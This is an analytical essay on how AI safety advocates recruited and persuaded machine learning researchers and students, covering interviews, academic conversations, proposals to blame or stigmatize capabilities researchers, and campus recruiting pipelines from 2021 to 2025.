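| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | Last | Last, tied | Last |

Gates and Burns thought the last three were great and knew that effective altruists liked them. The researchers objected to philosophy and fear, and in their written comments they also asked for evidence, less speculation and more material from people who build AI.

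Readers of the results suspected that researchers were objecting to the conclusion rather than its presentation, since Steinhardt's winning posts barely mention alignment. Gates's talk is evidence against this explanation, because it came second even though it is about alignment and existential risk throughout and Gates isn't an AI researcher. One reader suggested that the talk did well because it reported the opinions of people much like the audience and could therefore address their actual objections. The participants may also have favored the talk because they knew Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them. Gates thought this made little difference because they were willing to criticize the talk in their comments.

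Another reader asked how much the writers' status affected the result. A remark that seems deep from a famous researcher can seem speculative from a stranger, so the reader proposed showing the same texts under different names. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted they would have the money or access to run the test. Without it, it is unclear whether Carlsmith's text did worse because he is a philosopher or because he was writing about machines seizing power.

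A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the most probing objection, which was that the pilot assumed the arguments were correct and only their framing needed fixing. The commenter had skimmed the researchers' written answers and thought that many of them understood the basic case for safety but didn't accept it, for reasons that nobody had drawn out. It seemed "suspicious" to the commenter that effective altruists were staking so much money on AI safety while giving so little intellectual credit to experts who disagreed.

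Gates pointed to the interviews, which were about those disagreements, and didn't find the difference in priorities suspicious. Gates argued that effective altruists and AI researchers have different goals, and that someone with a "selfish worldview" could rationally go on doing AI research even if the risk were high. Pointing to the interviews was a fair answer. But the argument about goals explains disagreement by motive, when most of the doubters in those interviews had given reasons, and a researcher could easily take offense at it. Gates was replying quickly in a comment thread and accused nobody in particular, but the reply comes close to the claim that capabilities researchers are doing wrong, which other advocates would soon make openly.

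### Extinction after half an hour

Marius Hobbhahn's conversations in Tübingen and at European doctoral meetings were less systematic than Gates's interviews, and he kept no tally. Nobody paid him for them, so the complaint about money doesn't apply. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, he reported that most people were more open than he had expected, and that starting with extinction was the surest way to lose their interest.

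He thought this was because academics who heard that opening tended to think he wanted attention or to suspect a "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed robber promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth your wallet. He found this understandable, because he reacts the same way to claims that nuclear power stations or fertilizer will end civilization. He can't think of a detailed mechanism, so he doubts that the speaker is serious. His explanation is useful because it doesn't assume that the listener is defensive, since anyone who hears an enormous conclusion before the steps that lead to it has good reason to be wary.

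So he began with the steps. He might say that nobody can see why a trained system does what it does, or that systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and then ask what would happen if the system were very powerful. Often he only had to ask people to consider how good GPT-3 was, how fast such models were improving and what might go wrong in ten years if nobody understood them. He says people usually concluded that somebody ought to be working on the problem. Most academics also found deliberate harm, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much easier to believe in than a system accidentally getting out of control.

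A reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that wasn't alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that many of the conversations did get to extinction, but only after about half an hour. He also distinguished saying "We're all gonna die" from saying that there are plausible arguments about which even experts are very uncertain. Another reader worried that people who never hear about extinction will go on thinking that AI safety means fairness or self-driving cars. Raising extinction late mostly avoids this problem, but a doctoral student who leaves after ten minutes will have heard only the more respectable of Hobbhahn's reasons.

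Senior academics may have been more dismissive than students partly because Hobbhahn was junior. He suggested that he was much less experienced than they were, so they had little reason to defer to him. In Gates's interviews, age made almost no difference, and the people who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger. Sympathy rose somewhat with the ranking of a researcher's university, and those who accepted the arguments had more heavily cited work on average. Gates didn't correct these figures for the number of comparisons, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that professors were put off more by hearing the argument from a student than by the argument itself.

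Few people changed their work, though Hobbhahn tried to suggest something near each person's existing topic. For example, someone who trained systems by reward could study how to design better rewards, and someone who worked on neural networks could study how to interpret them. People liked these suggestions, but many preferred to redescribe their current project as safety work, which Hobbhahn admitted he had done himself. Gates had similarly noticed that interviewees who were asked "would you work on alignment?" seemed to consider whether they had room for a project close to what they were already doing.

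Part of Hobbhahn's case for explaining rather than convincing is that when he measured success by conversions, nearly every conversation felt like a failure. He came to think that talking to an academic was worthwhile even if they understood the problem and carried on with other work, because academics review papers, influence funding and teach the next generation. His reasons for the rule are therefore partly strategic. The rule still leaves listeners freer than trying to convince them would, because once they understand the explanation, they have done all the explainer hoped for.

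Hobbhahn thought the conversations had become easier over about three years because AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger and a few respected academics now worked on it. He allowed that he might also have become a better speaker, gained credibility by starting a doctorate, or lowered his standards. In a later note on the post, he wrote that people had become much more receptive, but he was describing lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and hadn't talked to many academics in the intervening year. Probably fewer than one in ten of the people he described changed what they did in any meaningful way. The note is good evidence that the public mood had shifted, but it tells us little about machine learning departments.

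### A plan to convince everyone

In 2022, while Gates and Hobbhahn were learning to expect less from a conversation, a behavioral scientist proposed a far more ambitious "grand strategy" on the Effective Altruism Forum. It began with the words "Convince everyone." Advocates would recruit all capabilities researchers into safety through one-to-one conversations until someone had solved alignment. They would learn from experience which approaches worked best and train newcomers, who would train more newcomers.

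The plan also relied on prestige. The proposer compared capabilities research to burning fossil fuels, and safety research to green energy. Oil companies pay well but lack prestige, and advocates, who couldn't outbid rich companies for staff, might lower the standing of capabilities research in the same way. Retreats, fellowships and enjoyable social events would make safety attractive. "Wining-and-dining" researchers might also help, as far as effective altruists felt comfortable with it. A collaborator wanted a document of the best arguments and replies, and suggested practicing on "lower stakes people" before approaching important ones.

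A researcher reading this could find all the complaints about recruiting confirmed in a few paragraphs. But the proposer believed that humanity's survival was at stake, asked for criticism and thanked those who gave it. The collaborator's rules for conversations included "be kind".

The longest reply, from a forum member called Max, advised strongly against going ahead. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and hundreds of thousands worked on AI, counting engineers. He argued that talking to each of them would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours, and perhaps millions, from people who could otherwise do safety research. Some leading researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. Most had well-paid, enjoyable jobs, and AI safety had too few mentors to take them all if they did join.

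Max also used simple mathematics to question whether capabilities researchers were the right people to recruit. If each doubling of effort in a field produces the same amount of progress, one extra person matters in inverse proportion to the number already there. If capabilities research has 100 times as many people as safety research, moving one person across speeds safety up by about 100 times as much as it slows capabilities down. Almost all the benefit comes from the added safety researcher, and it would be about the same if that person had come from physics. On this argument, advocates should recruit whoever will do the most good work. Max mentioned talented students who already shared effective altruism's aims, whom much of the movement was already recruiting.

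The collaborator replied that fewer than 1,000 people, in a few companies and top universities, were advancing general capabilities, so convincing them was feasible. Max accepted that this made the plan more practical but doubted that better arguments would be enough, given the incentives and the failure of earlier attempts. If advocates did try, they should learn from people such as Gates who had already talked to researchers, and wait for events that might make researchers more receptive.

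Max also warned that researchers might see an organized effort to get them alone and bring them round to a particular position as "weird or even ethically objectionable", and might then dismiss AI risk more confidently. Max offered no evidence for this. Gates's interviews ended on good terms, but they may not count against the warning, because Gates asked people for their opinions and paid them for their time, while the plan would have treated them as targets. The plan was also posted on a public forum where any of them could read it.

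### Prizes for persuasion

In the spring of 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments, some only a sentence or two long, that would show policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers why AI safety matters. The organizers wanted material for advocates to use in outreach, and the competition was a cheap way to get a lot of it.

Some readers on LessWrong, where the organizers announced the contest, strongly disliked the idea. They objected that it paid for persuasive arguments, which aren't necessarily true, that it paid for only one side of the question, and that it asked for one-liners, which leave little room for qualifications. The same worry came up later that year in the discussion of the Gates and Burns survey.

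A short argument can be sound, and the organizers could defend using one with a minister or chief executive who is too busy to read a long one. That defense is weaker for researchers, because Hobbhahn had found that they wanted detail and took papers more seriously than posts. Researchers look for flaws in claims as part of their job, so they will soon find one in a slogan, and may then assume that the longer argument behind it is no better.

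### The people who didn't reply

Gates, Burns and Hobbhahn worked with different people in different ways, but they agree that researchers responded better to concrete technical problems near their own work than to philosophy or talk of doom, and better to someone who wanted their opinion than to someone who wanted their agreement. I would put more weight on this if any of them had made the same argument to comparable researchers in two different manners. Instead, the content changed along with the manner, and Hobbhahn's gentler conversations also came later, when AI was more impressive.

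The larger limitation is that most of the invited researchers never took part. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors answered the cold emails. If that held throughout, it took more than 1,800 invitations to find 92 interviewees, and the 42 people who reported a lasting effect were about 2% of those Gates approached. Gates said the low response rate favored friendly, sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the money. Such people are less likely to resent an hour's conversation about the future.

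The email didn't mention AI safety, so most people who ignored it weren't refusing to discuss the subject. They may have been busy, or tired of surveys. Their silence doesn't show that they were hostile to recruiters, nor does it show that they would have been as warm as the 97. Even with the 97, Gates avoided questions that might annoy the least sympathetic, and the follow-up email didn't ask whether anyone had felt pressured. Hobbhahn's sample was also self-selected. He put up his poster at two doctoral meetings with about 350 students in total, and talked to those who chose to stop.

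## Blaming researchers for capabilities work, 2022 to 2025

Vael Gates and Marius Hobbhahn asked researchers what they thought and tried not to accuse them of anything. Some other advocates found this politeness hard to reconcile with their belief that AI may kill everyone. They reasoned that the people building it were doing something badly wrong, and that it was strange to chat with them at parties as if they had ordinary jobs. From 2022, these advocates argued on public forums that capabilities researchers were at fault and ought to stop. Their colleagues mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether blaming researchers would help.

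### The argument for blame

Advocates seldom set out the whole argument. It goes roughly as follows, and a researcher can reject it at any point.

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. A researcher can reply that such systems are impossible, far off or easy to control.
2. Capabilities research makes the catastrophe more likely. It might instead make AI safer, or leave the danger as it was.
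3. Your work is capabilities research. It might be safety research as well, or have nothing to do with powerful AI.
4. The danger would be smaller without you. Someone else might do the same work, or your share might be negligible.
5. The benefits of your work don't make up for the harm. They might, if AI cures diseases or if the work teaches people how to control it.
6. So you should stop this work. You might still do more good by staying, if a less careful person would take your job.

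Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, acknowledges that some reasonable people have worked through all the arguments and still put the probability of doom below 10%. But even a 5% chance of extinction would be a serious matter. To dismiss the worry because catastrophe is unlikely, a researcher has to think the chance is tiny or that nothing done now will affect it.

The link between capabilities research and danger is less obvious than advocates tend to assume. One skeptic on LessWrong described a race between knowledge, which makes AI easier to control, and hardware, which makes dangerous AI easier to build. On that view, most AI research is helpful, and only the people making faster chips add to the risk. Others worry about an "overhang". If researchers pause while chips keep improving, whoever starts again will have far more computing power, and progress may jump suddenly. A very capable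 system built early might also need tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run a single copy, which would leave it few places to escape to. Both arguments assume that hardware would improve at much the same pace if the research slowed down, which is doubtful because AI companies are among the chipmakers' best customers.

Even people who wanted to enforce a line between capabilities and safety research had trouble drawing it. In a 2022 argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member called for ostracizing capabilities researchers and another defended tolerance. Four years later, the defender wrote that the other member had been much closer to the truth, but that both should have asked what they meant by the two kinds of research. It made little sense to call one extremely good and the other extremely bad if nobody could clearly tell them apart.

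### Would someone else do it?

Much of the dispute is about replaceability, the extent to which others would do the same work if one person stopped. In 2022 a LessWrong member proposed persuading the top researchers at companies such as DeepMind to quit, to gain time. An objector replied that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent, the US National Security Agency and thousands of startups were all developing AI, and that solving alignment was a better use of effort than trying to stop them all. The proposer answered that very few people could do the work at the highest level and that second-tier laboratories were already ten times less effective than DeepMind. The proposer also doubted that the atomic bomb would have arrived as soon without Oppenheimer or von Neumann. Nobody in the exchange had measured any of this. A test would need to compare lines of research whose leading people left with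 similar lines whose leading people stayed.

Replaceability weakens the case for asking researchers to quit as well as the case for blaming them. If a company can replace a researcher within a month, the researcher does little harm by staying, and recruiters gain little by persuading them to leave. Advocates who want a resignation to slow AI down have to believe that the person is hard to replace, so they can't also reassure the person that the world will lose nothing if they leave.

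The excuse also works better for an individual than for a whole profession. The proposer thought that if many researchers left for ethical reasons, the executives who pay for the research might begin to see it differently. The advocate Samin made a similar point about the public in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. Samin answered "Nope" to the claim that "AGI is coming whether you like it or not", because the companies could not carry on if eight billion people knew what many LessWrong users know. A researcher could accept this and still expect a single resignation to change nothing, since it would not inform the public on that scale.

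Several people pointed out that the researchers most likely to leave over safety are the ones who care most about it, so a successful campaign could replace them with people who care less. The proposer called it naive to assume that worried researchers were restraining the others, and compared the argument to telling Iranian nuclear scientists to stay in their jobs to keep an eye on the radicals.

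Anthropic's founders based a company on a version of this argument. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* cites a criticism from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to saying "we are the good guys", doing a lot of capabilities research to gain influence, and then behaving more responsibly than everyone else. Some employees are less confident in the view than this criticism suggests. One person who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the work reduces existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake" at around 25%. The same person thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

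Even someone who ought to stop may not be blameworthy, because blame usually depends on what a person knew or should have known. The Anthropic employee used this argument to defend colleagues who don't believe their work is dangerous. An opponent answered that ignorance is a poor excuse, because someone who works hard to elect a politician they believe is principled bears some responsibility for cleaning up if the politician turns out to be a disaster. The opponent added that the law often holds companies liable for harm they didn't intend. The employee agreed that it was reasonable to accuse people at the big laboratories of something like negligence, but objected to "evil", which suggests that they intend the harm. The difference matters in practice because a person can answer a charge of negligence by looking into whether their work is dangerous.

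### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much the blame depends on things nobody knows. Every input here is an assumption, chosen for simplicity.

If capabilities research as a whole adds one percentage point to the probability of human extinction, and eight billion people are alive at the time, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. If everyone in the field bears an equal share, each person is responsible for 800 expected deaths in a field of 100,000, or 80,000 in a field of 1,000. If nine-tenths of what each person contributes would have happened without them, those figures fall to 80 and 8,000.

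| Assumed size of the field | Expected deaths per person | Expected deaths per person if the work is 90% replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people | 800 | 80 |
| 1,000 people | 80,000 | 8,000 |

At the same assumed risk, the results range from 80 to 80,000 expected deaths per researcher, depending on the assumed size of the field. Both sizes are defensible. In the argument over the plan to recruit every capabilities researcher, one side counted hundreds of thousands of people working on AI, and the other counted fewer than 1,000 who were advancing general capabilities. Changing the assumed risk widens the range further. If the field adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, the lowest figure falls to eight, and if the research makes extinction less likely, each researcher saves lives in expectation.

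Equal shares may be the wrong way to divide the total in any case, because a researcher deciding whether to quit wants to know what leaving would change, not the average contribution. One critic of the recruiting plan suggested assuming that each doubling of a field's size produces the same amount of progress. If risk also rises in proportion to progress, the last person to join a field of 100,000 adds about 70 expected deaths, compared with an equal share of 800. In a field of 1,000, the last person adds roughly 11,600, compared with an equal share of 80,000. The formula is crude, but it shows that a person can contribute far less than the average even if nobody would replace them.

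A master's student might write a thesis that makes a program slightly better at reading X-rays. An advocate who blames that student for 80,000 deaths assumes that only 1,000 people are responsible and that the student is one of them. The student belongs, if anywhere, to the larger field, and probably contributes less than its average member. Causing even 80 deaths would still be terrible, but the figure of 80 rests on a chain of guesses. Those guesses might give the student a reason to choose another topic, but they are a weak basis for telling someone else that they have done wrong.

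The same method can also be used to accuse the advocates. In 2025 one of them estimated that about 650 million of the people now alive would die within ten years, or about 65 million a year. If an AI could prevent all of those deaths, and capabilities research made it arrive 15 months sooner, the research would save about 80 million people, the same number as the expected deaths in the example. Hardly anyone expects AI to end death all at once, but the calculation explains why some people see delay as harmful. The advocate who gave the estimate argued that much of the case for slowing down depends on caring about future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Another participant disagreed, arguing that companies were doing so little about safety that slowing down would still be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

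### Researchers' replies

In 2022, a researcher who had worked early on at a big technology company's AI laboratory described mentioning the dangers of AGI over lunch as a faux pas, even though the group wasn't working on anything like AGI. It was distracting, because the question was deep and could draw people away from their work. It was rude, because it implied that work they all cared about was harmful for reasons far outside what they felt responsible for. It was also low-status, because it marked the speaker as "one of those LessWrong people", who supposedly cared more about a remote disaster than about discrimination happening now.

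The account supports the idea that people can feel accused when nobody has accused them. But the writer sympathized with the safety movement and was inferring what colleagues thought, which isn't the same as hearing from the colleagues themselves. The writer also theorized that most people in machine learning decide which moral problems are theirs by watching what their community rewards and punishes, so good arguments have little effect on them. This seems too harsh, since most of the doubters Gates interviewed that same year had given reasons, some of them good.

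The writer's example was a letter from June 2022. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked colleagues to sign a condemnation of Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on more than three million threads from a notoriously racist message board and used it to post over 30,000 messages there without saying that a machine had written them. According to the letter, Kilcher called this a prank. Well-known researchers signed within a day. The writer took the fact that they would publicly blame a fellow researcher by name as evidence that machine learning researchers follow social approval. It could equally be evidence that they blame people for specific acts with visible effects, a sensible standard that an accusation about future extinction can't yet meet.

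Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, sometimes answer by accusing the people slowing it down of causing deaths. Salon (2024) quotes the claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that the preventable deaths amount to "a form of murder". This claim has the same structure as the case against capabilities researchers and much the same weaknesses, since it depends on what a delayed AI would have done and on whether anyone else would have built it anyway. The Salon article also blames the people who warn of doom, saying that the loudest of them did more than their share to start the race and keep it going. This criticism has some merit, since safety worries played a part in the founding of the leading companies.

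Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, preferred to dispute their critics' premises. "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world," they wrote (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They said they wanted to engage with these critics but couldn't find a standard argument to answer, so they chose the closest thing to one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They wrote that one would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence. They have a business interest in the answer, but their reply at least addresses whether AI is dangerous rather than who has better motives.

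Some researchers avoid the charge by describing their work differently. Hobbhahn had noticed academics presenting their existing projects as safety research. A common version within effective altruism was that a capabilities job is training for a later career in safety. In the 2022 dispute over ostracism, a defender of these jobs said that they were the best way for many people to acquire the skills, and that someone who spent half a career on each would do much more good than someone who never worked on AI. The member calling for ostracism doubted that most people ever moved to safety. Both views depend on how many people actually make that move, and nobody in the discussion had the number, so outsiders could not tell a sincere plan from an excuse.

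Blame can also make people withdraw. In 2025 an alignment researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, joined a LessWrong discussion where commenters were debating whether people at AI companies were evil and had brought up Adolf Eichmann. The researcher found the comparison abhorrent and wrote that it "does not motivate me to interact with the people holding such positions". One commenter said the purpose was to work out what "evil" means. Another, who had quoted a description of Eichmann's careerism in a way that invited readers to apply it to the AI labs, defended the comparison. The researcher shared the worry about AI, worked on the problem and had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the thread seems to have put at risk the researcher's willingness to talk to these particular people.

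A supporter of faster AI development made a related complaint about effective altruism. This person still agreed with its other principles, such as using evidence and not discriminating against foreigners, but thought that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united members more strongly than any other. The complaint is about being treated as a heretic by one's own side, and shunning people might lead to more such complaints.

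### Gentle persuasion or ostracism

Byrnes was replying to the 2022 proposal to persuade top researchers to quit. He imagined an advocate saying "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse" to a capabilities researcher, who tells the advocate to get lost. He thought this would backfire: the researcher would then reject later approaches, even better ones, because they had already heard the argument and found it stupid. He recommended treating capabilities researchers as future allies and patiently explaining the case when the subject came up. He thought advocates could be blunter with people who already believed in the danger.

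The proposer had been blunt with members of EleutherAI, an online research group where many people took alignment seriously, and the conversation had gone fairly well. Another commenter warned that the same approach would not work at DeepMind or OpenAI, where most people didn't share those beliefs. The proposer replied that people only get really angry about an odd idea if they suspect it might be true, so anger at DeepMind might mean the advocates were halfway to persuading people there. This is a bad way to judge outreach, because an advocate who counts agreement as success and anger as progress can't learn from either reaction that the approach is failing.

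Byrnes offered no data either. His warning is plausible, and the OpenAI researcher's reaction in 2025 supports part of it, since being accused made that person less willing to deal with the accusers. But when Barnett and his co-founders were accused of destroying the world, they read their critics' book and answered it. To find out which reaction is more common, someone would have to follow researchers after a hostile contact and compare them with similar researchers who had a friendly one. Gates's follow-up covered only friendly interviews.

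The disagreement was partly about time. One participant in the 2022 discussion had argued for years against antagonizing the industry, using climate change as a comparison. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climatologists almost all agree about the danger, and limiting them would be far harder if the only recognized experts were petroleum engineers. In AI the engineers are the experts, so advocates needed their support. The participant gave up this position partly because their estimate of when AGI would arrive had moved from around 2040 to around 2030. Advocates who expect to have five years instead of 20 have less time for patient persuasion and may accept a higher risk of giving offense.

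The member who wanted capabilities researchers ostracized was thinking of the people they kept meeting at effective altruist events who built or sold AI for a living. The member was baffled that nobody seemed to mind, when much of the movement thought this was about the worst job a person could do. "If you're supposed to be high status in EA for doing good," the member asked, weren't you supposed to be low-status for doing the opposite? They argued that nobody would be so relaxed about a lobbyist for nuclear weapons. People who replied warned that the safety community was much smaller than the capabilities community and would fare worse if the two treated each other with contempt. The member had become vegan partly because of pressure from people they admired, and so thought friends' disapproval could also change what others did for a living.

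The two sides were partly arguing about different people. Disapproval works on people who want the approval of those expressing it, as the vegan did. That might include a young effective altruist considering a job at OpenAI, but not a professor who regards effective altruists as cranks. The member eventually suggested a milder approach than ostracism, asking people who entered capabilities work to make specific commitments beforehand and withholding the benefit of the doubt from those who wouldn't. Everyone in the member's own cryptocurrency venture group had promised to give away everything they made above $2 million after tax, but nobody worked out an equivalent promise for AI engineers.

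### Stigma as a strategy

*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023), describes what would happen if disapproval spread to the whole public. Miller posted the essay on 31 May 2023 as an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest that asked how likely anyone was to develop AGI by 2043. He argued that forecasters were neglecting public anger.

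In Miller's account, unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence would set off the backlash, and researchers would be the first to leave the field. They are used to prestige and good pay, and he thought they had few defenses against landlords, parents and potential partners who saw them as mad scientists. Most might go, because they could earn a good living in cybersecurity or computer games. Investors would then avoid AI companies as some already avoid tobacco, and lawyers, banks and caterers would refuse their business. Governments would find it easier to pass laws against something people already thought disgusting, as they had with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Miller took no position in the essay on whether any of this would be good.

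MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post by Soares, urged people to state their real beliefs about AI without shame. In a comment on the post, Miller asked for the courage to "morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry" as well, including those doing safety work inside the companies. He argued that advocates don't sound sincere when they say the industry is gambling with everyone's children but won't call its workers evil. He thought that after months of shame and ostracism, those workers should be able to redeem themselves by exposing what their employers had done.

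Soares hadn't asked for this. He explained in a footnote that by cowardice he meant what people say, not their tone, and acknowledged that arrogance can cause a backlash. When commenters began discussing whether people at AI companies were evil, he said the question was a slide into controversy and asked readers to resist that slide. But he thought it was relevant to ask whether someone who privately considers the work evil and keeps quiet out of embarrassment lacks courage.

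His evidence is also about a different audience. Of about seven national security professionals he asked to endorse the book he had written with Yudkowsky, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. An elected official at a dinner was more worried about superintelligence than the advocates at the table were willing to admit to being. This suggests that officials and public figures can take a blunt warning better than advocates fear, but he had asked these people for an opinion without blaming them for anything. MIRI reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book, which doesn't show hostility but gives no support for being blunter with them. A friend of his who had helped draft a California AI bill was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

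Miller defended stigma with historical examples, crediting it with a central role in the campaigns against slavery, misogyny and homophobia, and in the bans on landmines and biological weapons. One opponent, who at first couldn't see stigma being a good idea, conceded after these examples that "it's complicated". But the opponent noted that the campaigns against weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels had attacked companies, chief executives and politicians and largely left researchers alone, so attacking researchers was "sort of untested". The opponent also recalled that Constance Lytton, the British suffragette, described the policemen and prison guards who held her as good people and blamed their leaders.

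The same opponent thought that timing decides whether stigma works. Where most people are vegetarian, as in parts of India, disapproval seems to deter people from eating meat. Where few people are, calling meat-eaters murderers makes onlookers choose which side is bad, and most will decide that the accuser is. Miller replied that the public was already on his side and only needed to realize it. A survey gives this some support, with 55% of Americans agreeing and 12% disagreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But someone can think the risk deserves priority without thinking that AI researchers are wicked.

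Miller's own writing gives a reason to doubt that stigma would drive the right people out of the field. He noted in the 2023 essay that researchers in areas such as behavior genetics have endured moral condemnation for decades. Those who remain are unusually disagreeable and self-sufficient, because the others left or never joined. He expected AI researchers to be more sensitive to condemnation. But if most of them did leave, those who stayed would be the ones least affected by moral criticism, which is the problem critics of the 2022 proposal had raised. His prediction about talent hadn't come true by 2025, when he complained that AI companies were paying people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms, and that progress was faster than ever. The essay's forecast runs to 2043, so it may still prove right, but these two years count a little against it.

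Other commenters tried to condemn the work without condemning everyone who does it. Researchers might find little comfort in that distinction, but it leaves room for discussion. One commenter called several prominent figures in AI evil but said a rising researcher at an AI company might be doing something evil without being an evil person. This commenter argued that calling someone evil closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change their views gradually. Another believed that most people at the big companies were taking part in the worst atrocity in history, but that most of them were not evil.

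Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, feared that AI safety would become a movement that drove away the most competent people in machine learning. He sketched a future in which researchers who wandered into AI safety circles were told they were "worse than Hitler". When asked for specifics, he conceded in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that this was an "intuition pump", a story meant to bring out a feeling. Because he too wanted AI development to go more slowly, he thought he disagreed with the advocates he was criticizing much less about substance than about "vibes and culture". The Eichmann thread a little later came uncomfortably close to the future he had sketched, but it was one forum thread, and several participants argued against the Eichmann comparison.

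Researchers inside the companies have also made moral appeals to their colleagues. In 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and published a warning that AI could end humanity. According to Fortune (2026), his main call to action was to other lab researchers, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He framed this as a question about what the next few years would feel like, and they could hardly dismiss him as an outsider. One critic quoted by Fortune complained instead that his generalities would only frighten the public and lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle because he had revealed no private information about either Anthropic's or OpenAI's actions.

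## Recruiting through student groups, 2021 to 2023

Established researchers already had careers and plans, so some advocates preferred to recruit people who hadn't chosen yet. The grantmaker Claire Zabel wrote *A huge opportunity for impact*, a post encouraging people to become campus organizers for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local effective altruism groups. She thought top universities might be the best recruiting ground in the world, because they bring together so many gifted people at "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans".

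The older campus groups promoted effective altruism as a whole, with AI safety as one cause among several. Separate AI safety clubs spread mainly from 2022.

### From the stall to the payroll

Many groups followed the same sequence. A newcomer met the group through a stall, a mailing list or a friend who had joined. A specialist who supported university groups in Stockholm in autumn 2022 used the term "3-step rocket" for the opening sequence of a fair, an introductory lecture and a course.

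The course was usually an introductory fellowship, with several weeks of set readings and small discussions led by another student. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a departing president of Columbia University's group parodied the syllabus week by week, admitting that he exaggerated. In his version, the course began with how much good a person can do, then covered better and worse charities, the suffering of animals and, in the fourth week, the end of the world. It then covered longtermism, the view that people in the far future should matter a great deal to decisions made now, followed by AI. Participants spent a week on their own opinions and the last week on what to do next, such as going to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area.

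Organizers also offered individual attention. At one university, any student could book a walk with a committee member, who would explain effective altruism and give career advice. In 2024, EA Cambridge was still advertising a pizza social followed by a free six-week program with personal mentoring. One student described a facilitator who met each member individually, asked which causes interested them and invited complaints about the movement.

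Keen students then went to events off campus. Three months after joining, the future president of the Columbia group went to a conference in San Francisco, where he had about 30 one-to-one conversations, and then to a retreat for people who wanted to build longtermist groups. He went home believing that AI safety mattered most. He soon became the group's paid president and directed newer students to the same conferences and workshops. For career advice, groups relied heavily on 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that recommends careers based on how much good they might do and puts great weight on AI.

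### What organizers counted

Until 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) employed campus specialists at selected universities and tracked how many students there became "highly engaged", meaning that they understood the movement's principles, reasoned well and were taking significant action, such as planning a career around those principles. Its benchmark was at least eight such students a year for each specialist. CEA's *The recruitment opportunity* suggested that the best specialists would help about ten people a year into highly valuable jobs, worth tens of millions of dollars in all. It added that allowing for what the students would have done anyway might cut that estimate several-fold.

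The definition got simpler as it spread. In *A model for engagement growth in universities*, a co-founder of the Croatian group used "highly-engaged" to mean, roughly, people who give most of their energy to the movement's causes. This definition is much easier to apply because organizers can see who attends every event, but it leaves out whether the person reasons well.

*Bad omens in current community building*, by someone who had avoided their own university's group despite liking many of its ideas, uses two imagined newcomers to explain how this target affects an organizer. Alice has met plenty of people with sweeping theories. When she disputes an assumption in the first session, the facilitators thank her and carry on as if she had accepted it. Bob doesn't know what to do with his life. He finds the arguments persuasive, wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong, and rather hopes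 they are right. An organizer with one free hour, who has to show more highly engaged members by the summer, will spend it with Bob. The group can fill up with people like Bob without anyone lying or bullying.

Alice seems to be partly based on a real student, a friend of the writer's at another university, who accepted an invitation to criticize the arguments and then saw the course build on them anyway. The writer had also met organizers who introduced the movement by reading from prepared scripts, and others who, without asking students, kept notes on them in the kind of database that sales teams use. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them. This is one person's report of a private remark, but the remark is unusually frank about intent.

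Growth makes the problem worse. In the essay's example, an organizer produces ten highly engaged people a year, and two of them become organizers who do the same. If every organizer continued, there would be three after one year and 27 after three. Real groups don't grow like this because students graduate, but most members of a fast-growing movement will be new and will have learned its ideas from people who were also fairly new.

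Others disliked the measure for different reasons. Impact Academy, which trains people for such careers, rejected it because it scores everyone as either zero or one and rewards involvement in the community over doing good. Four organizers argued in *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups* that campus groups were probably much better at selecting people who agreed with them than at selecting people who were good at something.

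Someone who had talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania thought this criticism was unfair. They said the organizers knew the difference very well and privately aimed for good research, jobs and new projects. That answers the worry about talent, but an organizer who counted jobs instead of engagement could still think an hour with Alice was a poor use of time because she argues.

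### Five students at Columbia

At the end of one fellowship, the Columbia president asked his five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two chose global health and one chose climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had ever studied or worked on AI. He urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three.

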